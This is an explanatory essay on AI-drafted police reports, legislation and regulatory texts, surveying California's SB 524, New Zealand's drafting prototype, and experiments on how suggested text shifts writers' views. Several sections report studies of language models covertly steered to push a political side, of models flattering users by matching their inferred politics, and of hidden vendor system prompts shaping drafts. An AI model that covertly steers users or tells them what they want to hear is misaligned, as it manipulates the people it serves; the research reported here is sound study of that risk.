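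AW Attorneys' *SB 524* explains that the law covers AI that automatically drafts a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It therefore doesn't seem to cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot, although the chatbot could just as easily use the word "resisted".

The original bill would have made departments keep every AI-generated version. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police organisation, told KVPR (2025) that this would have significantly burdened short-staffed departments. Legislators narrowed the requirement to the first draft, which the California Legislature's analysis defines as the initial text "produced solely by AI". They also specified that an AI draft is not the officer's statement, presumably so that lawyers can't treat every correction as a change in the officer's story.

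#### Comparing the first and final versions

Suppose the man outside the shop goes to trial, and his lawyer obtains both versions of the report.

| First draft | Final report | What the lawyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| "He resisted" | "He resisted" | The AI supplied the word and the officer kept it |
| "He pulled his arm back" | "He resisted" | The officer chose the stronger word |
| "[INSERT any injuries]" | No mention of injuries | The AI prompted the officer about injuries, and the officer left them out |
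| No mention of raised hands | No mention of raised hands | Nothing, unless the lawyer watches the video |

When an officer leaves a word such as "resisted" unchanged in a single report, it is hard to tell whether the officer accepted it without thinking or watched the video and agreed with it. If officers almost never changed the drafts across many reports, even when the footage contradicted them, that would be good evidence of de facto delegation. But if a department requires officers to change 10 per cent of the words, they will make some edits only to meet the requirement.

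The first draft may also include details the officer supplied. Draft One does not store what an officer types or dictates beforehand, and logs only whether the officer gave any details. If the draft mentions a smell of alcohol that nobody brought up on the recording, the lawyer may not be able to tell whether the officer added it or the AI invented it. In Porto Alegre, the published prompt made it easy to tell what came from the human and what came from the AI. A legislature that kept first drafts of AI-written bills would need to keep the prompts too, so that readers could make the same distinction.

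Comparing drafts with final reports is technically simple. Axon (2025) describes how a language model can summarise officers' edits while leaving out personal details. It also describes using pairs of drafts and final reports to learn a department's preferred style, then deleting the pairs within six hours.

#### The first year

Nobody seems to have published an audit of how well police departments complied with SB 524 in 2026, or a comparison of the first and final report versions they kept. The law requires departments to keep drafts but does not require them to publish or study them.

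The Californian bill has at least affected Draft One. The EFF had pointed out that Draft One, as designed, could not comply with it. Axon then announced a feature for December 2025 that saves the original draft, and said it supported new legislation of this kind. The feature is available to police across the United States but is off by default, so a Californian department that uses Draft One has to turn it on or find another way to comply. It saves the text before the officer starts editing, but officers can lengthen a draft or add details before that point, and it is unclear from Axon's guide which version then counts as the original.

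The law does not seem to have deterred every department. San Diego's police prohibited AI-written reports earlier in 2026, but on 31 July they asked companies for information about tools to help write reports, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The head of the officers' union opposed the idea for now (McWhinney, 2026, *Head of Cop Union Opposes AI-Police Reports*).

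### New Zealand's explanatory notes

In New Zealand, a bill begins with an explanatory note. According to the government's New Zealand Legislation website, the note sets out the bill's policy and explains each clause. It is not law, but a busy legislator may read it instead of the clauses, much as some members of Congress read only a summary before voting. A judge can also consult it for evidence of what an ambiguous clause was meant to achieve.

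Suppose a clause in a bill requires a permit for "any vehicle from which a person sells food or drink", and the explanatory note says that it "requires food trucks to hold a permit". A legislator who reads only the note won't learn that the clause covers coffee carts. If a cart owner later argues in court that Parliament never meant to include carts, the note will support that argument.

As part of a six-month research programme, the Parliamentary Counsel Office, whose lawyers draft New Zealand's legislation, tested whether AI could write first drafts of these explanations. The test covered only bills that amend existing laws. Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI* describes how the company built the prototype. When the AI received a whole bill, its notes needed a lot of human revision. Clearer instructions helped with simple amendments but not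 enough with long, complex bills. The AI produced the best results when it was given one clause at a time.

Catalyst concluded that this method worked for any type of legislation, but the test covered only amendment bills. Working clause by clause could also make it easier to miss interactions between clauses, such as when a definition in clause 4 changes the effect of clause 9. The prototype used ordinary software to organise the bill and give the model relevant context, which should reduce this risk. Neither Catalyst nor Apolitical, a network for public servants that published a case study, gives an error rate. The office did not measure time savings, though its deputy chief executive, Andy Neale, has suggested that halving the time it takes to write a note would be a success.

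#### Better drafts and harder checks

Larger models generally wrote better notes, but their mistakes were harder to catch, and the team worried that drafters would trust these models too much. Suppose a small model makes ten mistakes in a set of notes and the drafter catches eight, leaving two. A larger model makes four, but they are subtle and the drafter catches one, leaving three, so the published notes are worse even though the draft was better. Aghion and Tirole's model gives another reason to expect this outcome, because in it a sensible principal checks a competent agent less.

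These numbers are invented, and a good enough model would make so few mistakes that the published notes would improve even if nobody checked its drafts. Catalyst trained a small model on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation to try to produce good notes at lower cost, but the office left the model size and the required quality of the drafts for a later evaluation to settle.

The prototype also let drafters compare several versions of a note. Where the versions differ, this seems more useful than a squirrel hidden in the text, because it draws attention to the meaning of a clause.

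### Memory, footage and the text of a bill

A lawyer who reviews an explanatory note has usually helped write the bill, so she knows why clause 4 covers any vehicle. She also has the whole bill and can compare each explanation with its clause. If the AI has skipped clause 7, the gap in the numbering will be obvious. If the explanation of clause 4 leaves out coffee carts, the omission is harder to notice, but anyone who reads both texts can find it, including an opposition legislator with a reason to look.

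There is no numbered list of everything that happened outside the shop to check the report against. An officer has to remember the raised hands or find them in the footage to notice that the report omits them, and a supervisor who reads only the report cannot notice the omission. The camera may not have recorded them either, if the officer was standing too close.

Police reports also often describe the officer's own conduct. A legislative drafter gains little from an explanatory note that leaves out coffee carts, but an officer accused of using too much force may benefit from a draft that includes the word "resisted" and omits the raised hands. The officer is the person best placed to correct the draft, but may then have a good reason not to.

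## Experiments on how suggested text changes writers

An officer accused of using too much force may want to keep a draft that favours him. Most people who edit AI text have no such motive, but they may still adopt the draft's position because it was the one in front of them. Researchers have looked for this effect in what people write, the opinions they hold afterward and the decisions they make. For a law, an effect on the text alone would matter, because courts enforce the words whether or not anyone believed in them.

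### An assistant that takes sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly told the model to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group, and bad when helping another.

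People with the assistant were about twice as likely as those without it to take its side in a given sentence. The assistant shifted the text by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. In a survey afterward, 45 per cent of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The effect on opinion was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, smaller than the effect on the text.

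Laziness explains only part of this. The fastest writers were the most affected, but the effect was still about a third of a standard deviation among people who spent four to six minutes on the task. Participants took only 11.5 per cent of their sentences whole from the assistant. Few noticed the slant. Ten per cent of those who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30 per cent of those who disagreed.

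The assistant also influenced which subjects came up. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, replaying their writing sessions to them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another already thought social media was harmful, but said they would probably have given a different reason without the assistant. Counting opinions for and against social media would miss this change in reasons. In a food truck ordinance, a similar change could lead to a rule about noise instead of one about blocked pavements.

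Bhat and colleagues call such assistants agenda-setting technologies. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people were more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had suggested it, even in the parts they wrote themselves. Some of this correlation may exist because people's topics shaped the suggestions, since the assistant continued whatever they had begun to write. The interviews are better evidence of which influenced the other, though there were only 19. The participants felt in full control because they could always change the text, as the mayor could with the six-page ordinance.

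### Later experiments and failed warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026 (described in Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received AI suggestions that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who received suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments can't account for the whole shift. If this carries over to legislatures, an aide who writes a bill with a chatbot may be more affected than a member who reads the same arguments in a memo.

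About 30 per cent of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of the words it suggested, and their opinions shifted too. They are not a random group, but they were probably the people who liked the suggestions least, which makes the shift harder to dismiss.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those without one did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterward, but "nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters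 of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Nobody knows how long the shift lasts, because both experiments measured opinions soon after the writing.

Warnings have reduced AI's influence on people in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject when they had read that it leaned towards the party they opposed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a similar benefit in a task where people classified images of tissue samples. The chatbot in the first study was openly arguing, and the task in the second had a right answer to check, whereas someone finishing a sentence with an assistant's help may not realise there is anything to resist.

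### Dividing a city budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to governing, reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide a city's remaining funds among four services. Each person proposed a division, sent it to a chatbot for comment, discussed it and then made a final decision. The researchers gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them so.

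The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from first proposal to final budget for people whose chatbot leaned against their party. Brackets contain 95 per cent intervals.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
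| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

Both groups moved about 8.4 per cent of the money. Some of this shift might have happened with any chatbot. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, the Democrats clearly differed only on education and veterans' services, and the Republicans only on education and public safety.

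About 54 per cent of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but it seemed to influence them as much as those who didn't. There is weak evidence that people who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less affected. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but framed the issues differently. For example, the conservative version talked about citizens' safety, while the liberal one talked about a more equitable society.

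In a second task, people discussed obscure policies such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The conservative chatbot moved Democrats towards policies that conservatives usually support. But the liberal chatbot raised support for liberal policies no more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one had already moved people in that direction.

Each "mayor" in the budget task wrote down budget figures before the chatbot responded, so the chatbot acted as an adviser rather than a drafter. An AI that proposed the first budget might have had more influence, but the experiment did not test this.

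### Assistants with no instructed bias

All of these writing and budget experiments used models that researchers had told to take a side, so a city council using an ordinary chatbot should not expect effects of the same size. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that voters who discussed an issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average, but deliberate steering accounted for this effect. The experiments with biased models are more relevant where somebody writes the model's instructions with a goal in mind, as DOGE did for SweetREX.

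In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied assistants without a hidden agenda. They asked 1,501 British adults about political propositions on subjects such as healthcare and immigration. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from one of those three answers, and participants could edit this paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

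People edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and usually slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. But readers who didn't know which version was which rated the opinions of writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers themselves 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

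These results measure how readers saw the writers, not what the writers believed, and the 4.5-point difference is small. The change in confidence could matter more for official documents. An agency's preamble might make the evidence for a rule sound firmer than the staff think it is, and a judge would have only the preamble to rely on.

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea is his. Ward Hussey wrote tax bills in a similar order. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, all participants wrote their own paragraph first, but most still chose the AI's. Writing first may protect a person's opinion, but it doesn't ensure that the final text expresses it.

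In a follow-up with 669 people, warnings such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme" had no reliable effect on how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the distortion. Generating several paragraphs and using a specially trained model to choose among them reduced it, but writers were less willing to accept the result.

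### What experts change and what editors miss

Expertise seems to make people edit more. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had researchers edit scientific abstracts for an imaginary conference, and paid them in a way that rewarded good work. When participants didn't know the source of the abstracts, they changed AI-written ones less than human-written ones, partly because the AI-written ones were easier to read. Participants with a PhD edited the AI abstracts more than others did. When participants knew the source, the difference in editing between AI and human abstracts largely disappeared, mostly because they edited the human ones less.

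Other experts then accepted or rejected the abstracts without knowing their source, and treated both kinds alike. This is reassuring about quality, but the findings to be summarised were already fixed, and many of the edits to AI text were stylistic, such as making sentences flow better. A lawyer could similarly polish every sentence of a bill without changing its 30-day deadline.

Editors can find omissions if they have something to compare the draft with. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts* (2026) looked at people with little experience of writing audio descriptions, the spoken accounts of a video that help blind viewers follow it. The participants had the video to work from, as a police officer has the body-camera footage. Of the 108 insertions they made in the weaker of two kinds of draft, 95 added information that the AI had left out. They made fewer edits to the better drafts,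 which is sensible if those drafts had fewer faults. However, the edits don't show how many omissions the participants missed.

People who check medical notes face the same difficulty. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

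Clinicians have been much less willing than online volunteers to accept AI text unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots seldom used the AI-drafted replies to patients available to them, and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. This may be because doctors know the patient and are responsible for the advice. The drafts may also have been worse for that purpose, since many came from GPT-4, which current models have long surpassed.

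### Petitions on Change.org

Better text does not necessarily achieve more. In 2023 the petition website Change.org introduced a tool that wrote a full petition from a short description. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access 11 weeks before Australians did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this delay to compare trends in the four countries.

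With the tool, the typical petition grew by about 54 words, or 49 per cent, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters thought petitions from writers with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days did not rise (the estimated change was −2.5 percentage points, with an interval from −6.4 to +1.3), and neither did the share that reached ten signatures.

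This null result is consistent with what happened to Clyde Vanel's lease bill, which was competently drafted but had no organised support. It provides little evidence about drafts that already have a decider's attention. Corpus and colleagues also did not test whether the tool changed what people asked for. Before the tool arrived, the most common verbs in petition titles were short ones like "stop" and "let". Afterward, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. Some of this change must be stylistic, but a petition to establish a speed limit on a road makes a different demand from one to stop lorries using it.

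### Trials with judges and officials

A few trials have involved people with real authority. The largest, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in using it, the second received the assistant but only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

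The judges with JudgeGPT later wrote opinions containing more text that a classifier attributed to AI. The researchers found little evidence that this changed how the opinions treated women or how much they favoured Muslims. Courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, about 6.3 per cent more at the median level of exposure, and appeals did not increase. The specific training also led judges to use the tool more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check.

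This is the best evidence so far that officials can use AI text without an obvious change in their decisions. But Mehmood and colleagues looked for two biases in the language, and a draft can influence a judgment in many other ways, such as by suggesting a longer payment deadline or leaving out one side's second argument. The judges had also heard the cases, so they could check the text against what they knew.

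*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, run on past cases, with Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official sends them questions. The AI suggested topics and drafted questions, which officials could edit, delete or add to. Officials with the AI did no better and were no faster than those without it, though they rated the system highly.

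The AI may have reduced the differences between officials. That would be good for claimants, whose benefits should not depend on which official handles the case. It would also be a form of agenda-setting power. If every official starts from the same list of questions, they may all miss the same one, and an employer's broken promise about safety can affect the decision only if somebody asks about it.

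The Manchester police trial also randomly assigned officials to use AI drafts, but it measured how long they took, not what they kept from the drafts. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) is a registered trial of an AI research tool with government officials in Sri Lanka, due to end in January 2028. No published experiment seems to have given legislators different drafts of a law.

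### Why legislators might respond differently

Jakesch and colleagues paid people $1.50 for about six minutes' work on a post with no real consequences. Legislators have more at stake, often know the subject, and may have staff to read the text and opponents looking for mistakes. Incentives seem to matter. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that people stayed close to AI drafts to a substantial degree, but that a reward for originality changed how they saw their own role.

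Other differences suggest that the effects could be larger in lawmaking. The volunteers had one short text to write, while a legislator may have dozens of long ones to review. They also wrote about subjects like the death penalty, on which many people already have an opinion. Few councillors have an opinion on how many days a water department should have to replace a meter, so a draft that sets the limit at 30 would probably meet little resistance. Opponents will point out the clauses they dislike, but nobody may be checking the others.

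The experiments give good evidence that suggested text can change what people write and think, but they can't be used to estimate how much of an AI-drafted law comes from the AI.

### An experiment with different first drafts

A direct test would randomly assign different first drafts to decision-makers and compare their final texts. Researchers could ask city councils to prohibit charges for stolen water meters, as Rosário did, and give them drafts that differ on two choices the request leaves open.

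| Group | Deadline in the draft | Exception for negligence in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 days | Yes |
| B | 60 days | Yes |
| C | 30 days | No |
| D | 60 days | No |
| E | No draft, only the request | No draft, only the request |

The draft's influence on the deadline is the difference between the average final deadlines divided by the difference between the drafted ones. If councils given a 30-day draft settled on 37 days on average, and those given a 60-day draft settled on 52, the influence would be (52 − 37)/(60 − 30), or 0.5. A result of 0 would mean that councils rewrote the deadline to suit themselves, and a result of 1 would mean that the whole difference between the drafts survived.

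Group E would show what councils choose without a draft, a comparison missing from nearly every real case. Suppose 60 per cent of its councils wrote an exception for negligence, but only 25 per cent of those in groups C and D added one. Leaving the exception out of the draft would then have kept many councils from adopting one they would otherwise have chosen.

Councils might also keep a deadline because they don't care about it. To check, the researchers could later show each council both versions and ask which it prefers. A council that kept 30 days but prefers 60 would have ended up with a rule it didn't want, while one that likes both equally would have lost nothing. To test whether people check a machine's text less, the researchers could tell some councils that a human lawyer wrote the draft and tell others, given the same draft, that an AI wrote it.

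The experiment need not be very large. Each council produces one text, so it counts as one observation however many members it has. If an exception appeared in 80 per cent of final texts when the draft included it and 40 per cent when it did not, about 20 councils in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the rates were 60 and 40 per cent, the same chance of detection would require about 95 councils in each group.

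Realism is harder to achieve. In a training exercise, councillors would have their usual knowledge and could have their usual staff and opponents, but the result would not affect any residents. With a real ordinance, residents would get a deadline that depended partly on chance. The council could agree beforehand that either deadline was acceptable, but considering the choice in advance would spoil the test.

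Switching a legislature's drafting tool to a new model could create a natural experiment. If the new model usually wrote deadlines of 60 days where the old one had written 30, researchers could check whether deadlines in new laws lengthened at the same time. They would need the prompts and first drafts from before and after the switch, which few legislatures are known to keep.

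## What language models write when instructions leave choices open

Suppose a councillor asks a language model to "write an ordinance requiring property owners to clear snow from the pavement outside their buildings". The request specifies the subject and roughly who must do the work. The table lists five choices the request leaves open, with a plausible draft and an alternative for each. These examples are illustrative and were not generated by a model.

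| Choice | Plausible draft | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to clear snow | Every owner of a building | Every owner except those too frail to shovel |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the snow stops | 9 a.m. the next morning |
| Penalty | A $100 fine | No fine, but the city clears the snow and bills the owner |
| Burden of proof | The owner must show that they cleared the snow in time | The city must show that they did not |
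| Expiry | None | The ordinance lapses after three winters unless the council renews it |

All of the plausible drafts look routine, but some of the choices in them matter a lot. An owner who shovelled at dawn, before the wind blew more snow onto the pavement, would struggle to prove it, so who bears the burden of proof could decide many cases. The expiry date is the easiest choice to miss, because simply leaving it out makes the ordinance permanent.

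### Where a model's defaults come from

A language model starts by learning to predict text, so it tends to fill a gap with whatever usually appears there.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When they told the models to give only one answer, 74.5 per cent of the replies to English prompts used US rules, and 53.3 per cent of the replies to Chinese prompts used China's. Models from Chinese companies used US rules even more often in English, in 81.1 per cent of replies. Without the instruction to give only one answer, many replies compared several countries or stayed general.

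A draft ordinance has to be specific, so asking a model for one is like demanding a single answer. An Irish council that writes its request in English and doesn't mention Ireland might get a draft with American assumptions about who owns the pavement. Training text is a likely reason, but Wang and Suresh note that their test cannot separate its effect from the effects of later training or of adjustments that companies make for different regions.

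Developers next train the model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters probably prefer a finished ordinance to one full of blanks, which would teach the model to fill in a deadline without asking, as ChatGPT did in Porto Alegre. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Some developers also write down how the model should behave. Anthropic has a document called Claude's constitution, and in training it rewards the model for answers that reflect the values the company has chosen, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). One of the constitution's principles is to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth. Governments, as customers, can press developers to change such rules. A US executive order of July 2025 aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government, though it was unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says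 GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). These rules are mostly too general to settle specific drafting choices, such as who has to prove that an owner cleared the snow.

The company that runs a product can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually doesn't see. Anthropic uses one to repeat its instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. A company that sells drafting software to cities could use one to put a fine in every ordinance, and a councillor using the software might think that the model added the fine without being told to, or that such fines are normal.

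### Agreement with the user

A model's draft can also depend on what the user seems to believe. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put the same US survey questions to six models and changed only how the person asking described themselves. When the person gave no description, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 most partisan questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

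In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's stated opinion from that of a political label. Some of the 13 models responded more to opinions and others more to labels. When a user gave both, the answer usually moved by less than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers also gave five of the models a political persona through system prompts. This changed the models' starting positions a great deal but had little effect on how far users moved them. A vendor's system prompt may therefore change a model's defaults without making it less agreeable.

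If the model correctly guesses what the user wants, agreeing with the user reduces the drafter's influence, because the draft moves towards what the decider wants. A councillor who mentions being a landlord might get a longer deadline for clearing snow, and might welcome it. But the model is relying on a stereotype, and a landlord who has slipped on ice may want a short deadline. If the user is an aide, the draft could reflect the aide's opinions instead of the councillor's.

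### Reasons for Romanian laws

Two studies have compared what models and people wrote about the same real legal texts. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, six models received descriptions of 15 changes to Romanian law and wrote the statement of reasons that would probably accompany each one. Each model made five attempts at each change, producing 450 texts. Another language model then scored each text from 1 to 5 for how close it was to the official statement.

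GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Laws that carried out European Union directives or made procedural changes were the easiest, averaging 4.53 across the models. A proposal to set aside money for a particular religious institution was among the hardest, at 3.93. For unusual proposals like this, the models gave plausible general reasons instead of the actual political ones.

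The same thing could happen with the snow ordinance. The council took up the subject because a resident broke her hip outside an empty shop. If the instructions leave that out, a model can still easily write that clear pavements protect pedestrians, but its draft might make shopkeepers responsible for the snow, which would leave nobody responsible for it outside empty shops.

The study concludes that ignorance of the context is a bigger risk for legislators than a stable ideological lean. Its scores don't measure ideology, so they support the claim that ignorance is a risk better than the claim that it is the bigger one. The scores are also rough, because the scoring model never gave less than 3 and tended to favour longer texts, and the three best models wrote roughly twice as much as the others. Official statements of reasons also don't always give a politician's real reasons, so a model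 could match the statement without identifying the real motive.

### Comments on American regulations

In the larger study, *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments that 44 US federal agencies received between 2016 and 2026, and linked many of them to particular provisions in proposed and final rules. They used this collection to build DOCKETBench, a benchmark covering 558 rulemakings and 43,371 distinct claims by commenters. They asked five models how each proposed rule should change, and used another model to check whether any commenter had made the same claims as the five models.

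Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims matched a human commenter's claim. Most of the rest addressed a topic that commenters had raised but made a new point about it. Where a model and a commenter addressed the same point, the researchers recorded how often the two took the same side.

| Model | Group it agreed with most | Group it agreed with least |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Industry, 68% | Labour unions, 61% |
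| GPT-5-mini | Government, 65% | Labour unions, 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Government, 68% | Labour unions, 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government, 47% | Labour unions, 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government, 68% | Expert organisations, 40% |

The gap between the two groups is only 7 points for GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, and 17 to 30 points for the others. Current models are stronger, so their gaps may be small too, though nobody seems to have run the benchmark on them. Other human commenters also disagreed with unions fairly often, but less often than the models did.

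The unions and the models differed more in the kinds of claims they made than in the sides they took. About three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models'. The next table compares GPT-5-mini with human commenters.

| Share of claims that | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
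| Make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The question put to the models partly explains this, because asking how a rule should change implies that it will go ahead. The human commenters weren't asked that question and could simply say that they hated the rule. But the question doesn't explain why so many of the models' arguments were procedural. Spangher and colleagues suggest that the formal language of a proposed rule leads models to write like the lawyers and officials who produce such documents. On the snow ordinance, a model writing this way might suggest a clearer notice of violation, while a postal worker would describe the corner where people keep falling.

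The researchers also told the models to write on behalf of particular groups, such as unions, but this raised the share of claims that matched a human one by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models covered more of what people had said, mainly because most of them wrote several times as many claims. Giving GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other rules helped more, raising its share of matching claims from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent. A council that wants its ordinance to deal with postal workers' problems should therefore give the model statements from postal workers, since telling it to consider postal workers may not do much.

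DOCKETBench tests how models criticise a draft, so it is indirect evidence about how they write one. A model that rarely mentions safety when reviewing a rule may also leave safety provisions out of its own drafts, but the benchmark does not test this.

The collection also provides evidence against the view that agencies have essentially settled a rule before they take comments. About 43 per cent of proposed provisions did not survive into the final rule. Agencies took wording directly from 11 per cent of the comments linked to provisions they modified and 26 per cent of those linked to provisions they added. The last two figures leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, so a typical comment has less influence than they imply.

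### Developers' own measures of political lean

Language models have usually scored left of centre on political questionnaires. *POW* (2025), which maps the range of political positions that models will express, found that newer models from most providers were further left and more liberal by default than older ones, but would also express a wider range of positions.

Developers prefer to measure how models respond to ordinary requests. Anthropic's test checks whether a model gives equally thorough and helpful answers to prompts from opposing political sides. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

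These scores depend partly on which model does the grading. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader for 250 of the prompts. Llama 4's score differed the most between the two graders. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them, though polite and neutral, did not do what the user had asked.

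OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics to look for signs of bias, such as one-sided coverage. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's actual responses showed any political bias. Most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics, so that figure is weak evidence of how it would draft a rent law.

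A model could get a perfect score on either test and still have strong drafting habits. For example, if it were asked for one ordinance that is strict with property owners and another that is lenient, it might write both with equal care but make both permanent, even though neither request specified a duration.

### Why quiz answers may not predict drafting

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared what models say about politics in general with how they respond to specific proposals. He gave 66 models the policy questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer before elections, then gave leading models official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and told them to vote yes or no.

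On the questionnaire, models mostly agreed more with parties further to the left. On the referendums, the eight models that could be analysed were mostly closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side's recommendations its votes would follow. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, whether the change was progressive or conservative. If a council used such a model to screen ideas, the model might favour the status quo, whichever party had proposed the change.

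The sample of eight models is small, and part of the difference may come from replacing a four-point scale with yes-or-no answers. The votes took place between 2021 and 2026, so the models' training data may also have included some of the results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote a suspiciously high 97.9 per cent of the time. A model could appear centrist by reproducing known results rather than assessing the proposals.

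Other evidence suggests that quizzes are a poor guide to what models write. Törnberg and Schimmel asked models which answer the person giving the survey wanted to hear. With no description of that person, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time. Asked who was likely to be giving the survey, they mostly named a researcher, pollster or academic. Some of the political lean that quizzes measure may therefore be agreement with an imagined researcher, which may not arise when a councillor asks for a snow ordinance.

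The test closest to drafting comes from Sweden. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models to complete 77 writing tasks, including policy briefs and speeches, on each of 107 policy proposals. When the prompt didn't specify a side, ChatGPT's model mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok mostly wrote text that gave only supporting arguments on 50, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any proposal.

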